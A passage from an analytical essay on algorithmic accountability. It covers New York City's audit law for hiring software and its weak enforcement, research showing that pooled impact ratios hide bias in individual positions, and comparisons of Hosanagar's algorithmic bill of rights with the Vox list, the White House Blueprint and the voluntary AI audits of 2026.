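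The audit is narrower than Hosanagar's because it doesn't have to check the training data or how the model works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had both.

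The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law gives employers a lot of room to decide that theirs don't count. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call it "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether a missing report is a violation.

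The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but a low one could help a plaintiff suing for discrimination, so a client may think a fine for not publishing would be cheaper.

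The law also tests Hosanagar's idea of user responsibility, since it relies on job seekers to read the reports and choose where to apply. Trained students often failed to find the reports, none of which explained enough to guide a decision. Candidates can ask for an alternative to the tool, but an employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, so a candidate's only control may be the choice not to apply.

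Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), three quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department found one problem when it examined 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

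Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. They also report that the department saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint. The department will probably keep missing employers that publish nothing, because it relies on complaints and applicants rarely know there is anything to complain about.

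The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now runs it with a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to the law firm's clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools, which is the first step of the audit Hosanagar proposed seven years earlier.

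### Audits that pass too easily

Better enforcement would not help much if the audits themselves missed the bias, and Bommasani and colleagues found that they can easily miss it. They analysed about 4 million applications that pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Taken together, the results look acceptable, since the software recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

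The researchers then examined each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a significant impact ratio below 0.8 for black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions had such a ratio. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward.

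Adding a second job to the invented example shows how pooling hides this. Suppose that the same vendor's software also screens for a warehouse job, where it favours women:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 120 (50%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 0.6 |
| Warehouse job | 24 of 80 (30%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both jobs | 84 of 200 (42%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 1.0 |

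The vendor could truthfully report a perfect ratio even though each job fails the four-fifths test on its own. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead researchers, used a similar warehouse and finance comparison in an interview for Dunham's (2026) *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. Dunham argues that a passed audit can give employers a false sense of security, since many ask the vendor whether it has passed one and then move on.

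Only about 40 per cent of applicants in the study reported their race, and the researchers did not test whether the games predict who will do a job well. The data also end before enforcement of Local Law 144 began, so they don't show how audits under that law would have turned out. They do show disparities among real applicants, even though Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model and outside researchers, whom it funded, had checked seven models and confirmed that it constrained them during training. Even an independent audit before deployment, which Hosanagar demands, would therefore need to be followed by another afterwards.

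Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure impact for each position and that policymakers give independent researchers more access to hiring data. The first change could conflict with the city's current guidance, which describes an audit using data a vendor has pooled from several employers. Measuring each position separately would also make some audits harder, because a position with only a few dozen applicants may have too few women or black candidates for a reliable ratio. Employers already leave out many small groups for this reason. In the reports the Cornell researchers collected, a fifth of the impact ratios were missing, mostly those for indigenous groups.

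## Later AI bills of rights and the question of enforcement

Two months after Hosanagar's book came out, the news site Vox published a longer algorithmic bill of rights, *10 things we should all demand from Big Tech right now* (Samuel, 2019). Samuel started from Hosanagar's proposal and asked ten experts, including Hosanagar, to name a protection that the public needs "enshrined in law". In October 2022 the White House published its own list, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Both lists fill gaps in Hosanagar's, but neither had legal force.

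### Three lists compared

Some of the ten demands that Samuel collected are close to Hosanagar's pillars. One is a right "to exert some degree of control over the way algorithms work", which is almost exactly how he describes user control. Others go well beyond his list and would let people refuse consent to any AI application that materially affects their lives, move their data between providers, and seek redress if an algorithm treated them unfairly.

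Hosanagar's fourth pillar gives users a duty to be aware of algorithms' consequences. The Vox version's demand for algorithmic literacy replaces that duty with a right to free educational resources. This is fairer, since few people can be aware of consequences they haven't been taught to look for.

The White House list grew out of the 2021 op-ed in which Nelson and Lander drew the same constitutional analogy as Hosanagar. They led the president's science office, and they suggested several rights that Americans might have. These included freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited, and "meaningful recourse" for people whom an algorithm harms. After a year of panels, listening sessions and written comments came the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which has five principles:

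- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release and monitor it afterwards, and they should be prepared to withdraw it.
- Protection from algorithmic discrimination. People should not face unjustified different treatment or impacts because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic.
- Data privacy. Companies should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in how companies use it.
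- Notice and explanation. People should know that an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a problem right.

| Protection | Hosanagar's book | Vox, 2019 | Blueprint, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of training data | Pillar | Not listed | Part of the reports expected from companies |
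| Explanation | Of the algorithm's procedures | Of factors, weights and effects in a specific situation | Of how and why an outcome came about |
| Control | Some control for users | Feedback and consent | Opting out, and a say over one's data |
| Freedom from discrimination | Not listed | Evidence of testing before rollout | A principle, with testing before and after release |
| Evidence that the system works | Not listed | Not listed | A principle |
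| Appeal or redress | Not listed | Redress | Human review and remedy |
| Independent review | Not listed; audits added elsewhere | Public reviews of systems that went wrong | Independent evaluation |
| Users' awareness | A duty | A right to education | Not listed |

### What the Blueprint adds

Hosanagar's pillars might help a woman find out that a lender or employer had discriminated against her, but none of them states that lenders and employers must not discriminate. The Blueprint does, and it makes the people who design, develop and deploy a system responsible for preventing discrimination. They should check for proxies, such as an address that stands in for race, and keep testing for disparities as long as the system is in use.

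The science office also expected new testing when deployment conditions differ, and warned against assuming that test results from one setting apply in another. That is good advice for hiring software, where Bommasani and colleagues later found disparities in individual positions that did not show up in the pooled figures. The company they studied, pymetrics, had taken part in the consultation, and its chief executive spoke on one of the panels.

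The principle on effectiveness would have helped the babysitter whom Predictim scored, because it covers evidence about performance, which Hosanagar's list left out. Under the Blueprint, developers should justify each piece of data they use by more than its historical correlation with the outcome. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, told Vox she was very happy to see effectiveness given such prominence, because many systems in wide use "simply do not work".

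The Blueprint's right to an explanation is also broader than the one in Europe's GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Blueprint's right applies even when the automated system is only one input to a decision. For sensitive areas such as criminal justice and employment, the office wanted models that people could understand by examining them directly. This would rule out many machine-learning systems, including some that perform well, and Hosanagar never asked for it.

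The biggest addition is a way to reach a human. One of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's examples is a patient who could not get pain medication because the hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. She found out why, but the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. Hosanagar's transparency pillars would have given her only the explanation she had already found.

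The Blueprint calls for a human reviewer with the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer overrules the software, the organisation should update the decision throughout the system and undo the consequences of the old one. It should also train staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

None of Hosanagar's pillars includes a right of appeal or redress, although the ACM principles include redress. He comes closest with the Facebook flag, which he described to TechTarget as a way of keeping a human in the loop. But users flag other people's posts, so flagging is not a model for contesting decisions about themselves.

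Only Hosanagar puts a duty on users. The Blueprint's nearest equivalent is the training it recommends for anyone who administers a system or interprets its results. This is arguably a better use of the same idea, because a bank officer who understands how a credit model can go wrong can do something about it, unlike the borrower.

### Did Hosanagar influence the White House?

When the Blueprint came out, Hosanagar told Vox that he had "proposed the key tenets" in his 2019 book and that it was good to see an AI bill of rights at last. His proposal did come earlier, but his remark isn't evidence that the White House used it.

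Hosanagar does not appear in the Blueprint's 115 endnotes or its long lists of the people and organisations consulted. Nelson and Lander did not mention him either. The science office named other principles related to its own, including the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and the fair information practice principles, which derive from a 1973 report to the US government on computerised records. The ACM's connection to the Blueprint is better documented than Hosanagar's, since the ACM's US policy committee answered the office's request for information on biometric technologies.

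Others have given him more credit. *Internet Trends 2019* (Meeker, 2019), a widely read slide deck about the technology industry, called him the "original proposer of an Algorithmic Bill of Rights". He may have been the first to use the name, but Samuel pointed out that people had called for such protections before. *AI Bill of Rights* (2023), a post by the law firm Baker Botts, described his proposal as "re-emerging as a topic of interest", which is weak evidence that it influenced policymakers.

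### Who would make companies comply?

Hosanagar hoped large technology companies would adopt his list voluntarily. He told TechTarget that careless companies risked a backlash from consumers and possibly regulators, and that published audits could win back trust. He said companies that acted first on transparency could also help prevent very heavy privacy regulation, which he did not want either.

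getAbstract's reviewer found this surprisingly naive. The largest companies owe their dominance to algorithms that they keep secret, the reviewer argued, and they are unwilling to protect consumers from them. The reviewer for The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, liked the bill but asked whether people who make "piles of money" from the unexamined growth of algorithms would voluntarily restrain themselves.

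Hosanagar's other statements partly answer this objection. He wasn't relying on goodwill, since he also wanted regulation and wrote in his *Gazette* essay that companies should be required to have audits. But his case for voluntary action assumes that companies expect something worse if they do nothing, which they will only while lawmakers look ready to act.

Hosanagar did not want that threat to include breaking up the large platforms. He rejected Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal as too costly, arguing mainly that the technology sector drives economic growth and creates many jobs. Warren also wanted to stop a company from running a marketplace while selling its own products there, as Amazon does with Amazon Basics. Hosanagar told VentureBeat that this went in the right direction but was infeasible, because a new platform has no users and must offer some services itself to attract them.

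That point is fair for start-ups but weak for Amazon, which has had plenty of users for years. A better reason to leave break-ups out of an algorithmic bill of rights is that they would not change how any particular algorithm treats people, since two smaller companies could keep using the same biased model.

### The algorithmic safety board

Hosanagar thought lawmakers were in a "cat-and-mouse game" with technology, which has usually changed by the time they understand it. In his book, he therefore proposed an algorithmic safety board, an independent body of experts that would educate lawmakers and help them decide what to regulate. He compared it to the Federal Reserve and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets.

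Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for his work on interface design, had suggested such a board in 2016. He discussed it in Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?* (2017). According to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*, his board would review how important programs work and disclose what it found. It would also investigate failures and tell the public about them, as transport investigators do after a major accident.

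*Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (Shneiderman, 2023) takes the National Transportation Safety Board as its model but also considers alternatives. Existing agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission might take on the work. Accounting firms could audit algorithms as they audit financial statements, and insurers could guide developers as they now guide the construction industry.

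The agencies in these comparisons have quite different powers. The transportation board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. The Federal Reserve and the futures commission can write binding rules and punish firms that break them. Hosanagar used the stronger agencies for his comparison, but the work he described to VentureBeat, advising and educating lawmakers, requires none of their powers.

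An investigating board would suit failures that everybody notices, such as a crash. People rarely complain about unfair hiring decisions, as New York City's experience shows, so a board meant to find such decisions would need the power to demand companies' records before anyone complains.

### A bill of rights without legal rights

The Blueprint did not settle the question of enforcement. Its legal disclaimer describes it as non-binding and not US government policy. The Blueprint creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, and even federal agencies don't have to comply with it. The disclaimer also allows that police might sometimes withhold notice of a system to protect their sources and methods.

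This was partly because the science office, which wrote it, advises the president and has no power to make law. But Nelson and Lander had earlier suggested ways to enforce the rights. The federal government could refuse to buy products that violated them, require its contractors to use only technologies that complied, or adopt new laws and regulations. The final document acknowledges that some protections would need new laws, but takes no position on any bill.

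Reactions to the Blueprint were divided. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) quoted praise from ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, who wanted protection from discriminatory AI to match the constitutional protection from government, and criticism from Khari Johnson of *Wired*, who called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". Haven, in *AI Bill of Rights*, defended it as a move away from letting companies police themselves and towards protecting people's rights. Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections* found that the agency actions announced alongside the Blueprint made clear progress in areas such as finance and hiring, but not everywhere.

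Johnson's criticism is hard to answer where private companies are concerned, because they can ignore the principles without penalty. Meredith Broussard, a data journalism professor at New York University, told Vox that she expected the government to ask for voluntary compliance. She predicted that this would not work and that enforcement would then be necessary.

Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, called the Blueprint "an insult to both AI and the Bill of Rights", according to ITIF's *6 Reactions to the White House’s AI Bill of Rights*. He argued that Americans need no separate rules for algorithms because laws against discrimination and unlawful surveillance already apply to companies that use AI. He also thought that describing AI as a threat to democracy would discourage graduates from working on it and weaken the United States in its competition with China.

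Broussard agreed that existing law covers a mortgage system that discriminates against applicants of color, but she concluded that the government should enforce that law. Her conclusion is more useful, because a company can break a law for years if nobody examines its decisions.

Castro's argument works best for lending. American credit law already requires lenders to give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so Hosanagar's mortgage applicant already gets some of what he wanted for her. The argument works less well for hiring, where a rejected applicant generally has no right to know why a program screened her out. A ban on discrimination also wouldn't help the patient with the dog's medication history, who needed someone to correct a mistake.

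### From the Blueprint to the outside auditors of 2026

The Blueprint had some effect for a time through other government action. According to ATARC's *Unpacking OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2024), President Biden's executive order on AI extended the Blueprint's recommendations by calling on companies to test and evaluate their systems and report the results. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025.

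He did not need to revoke the Blueprint because it had never been government policy. It remains available in an online archive of the Biden White House. The archive also holds the White House's collection of endorsements, *What They Are Saying* (2022), which now carries a notice that it is historical material "frozen in time".

In March 2026 the Trump White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome, and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator. This approach is close to Castro's position and would exclude a safety board with its own powers.

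State legislators have had little success passing bills under the name "AI bill of rights." A New York bill introduced in 2023 followed the Blueprint closely, including its right to deal with a human instead of an automated system, but it did not become law. Florida's Senate passed an Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights in March 2026, but the state's House did not pass it before the regular session ended. Much of the Florida bill concerned chatbots and children, so it would have done little for someone refused a loan.

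Voluntary audits have fared better. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies had signed in September. Large technology companies are now volunteering for audits, much as Hosanagar had hoped in 2019.

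These audits probably differ from the ones Hosanagar had in mind. He wanted auditors to examine particular algorithms used for socially important decisions, checking the training data, the model and its outputs. The new agreement covers six companies that develop AI or supply the technology for it, and the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 are for internal controls, a company's own procedures for managing risk. A developer could follow all its procedures and still supply a model that rejects more women than men.

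The agreement also leaves out most of the organisations that make the decisions. A bank or employer that uses one of these companies' models to screen applicants can leave its results unaudited unless another rule, such as New York City's, applies. The six companies must also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, when it may not yet be clear what the auditors should check.
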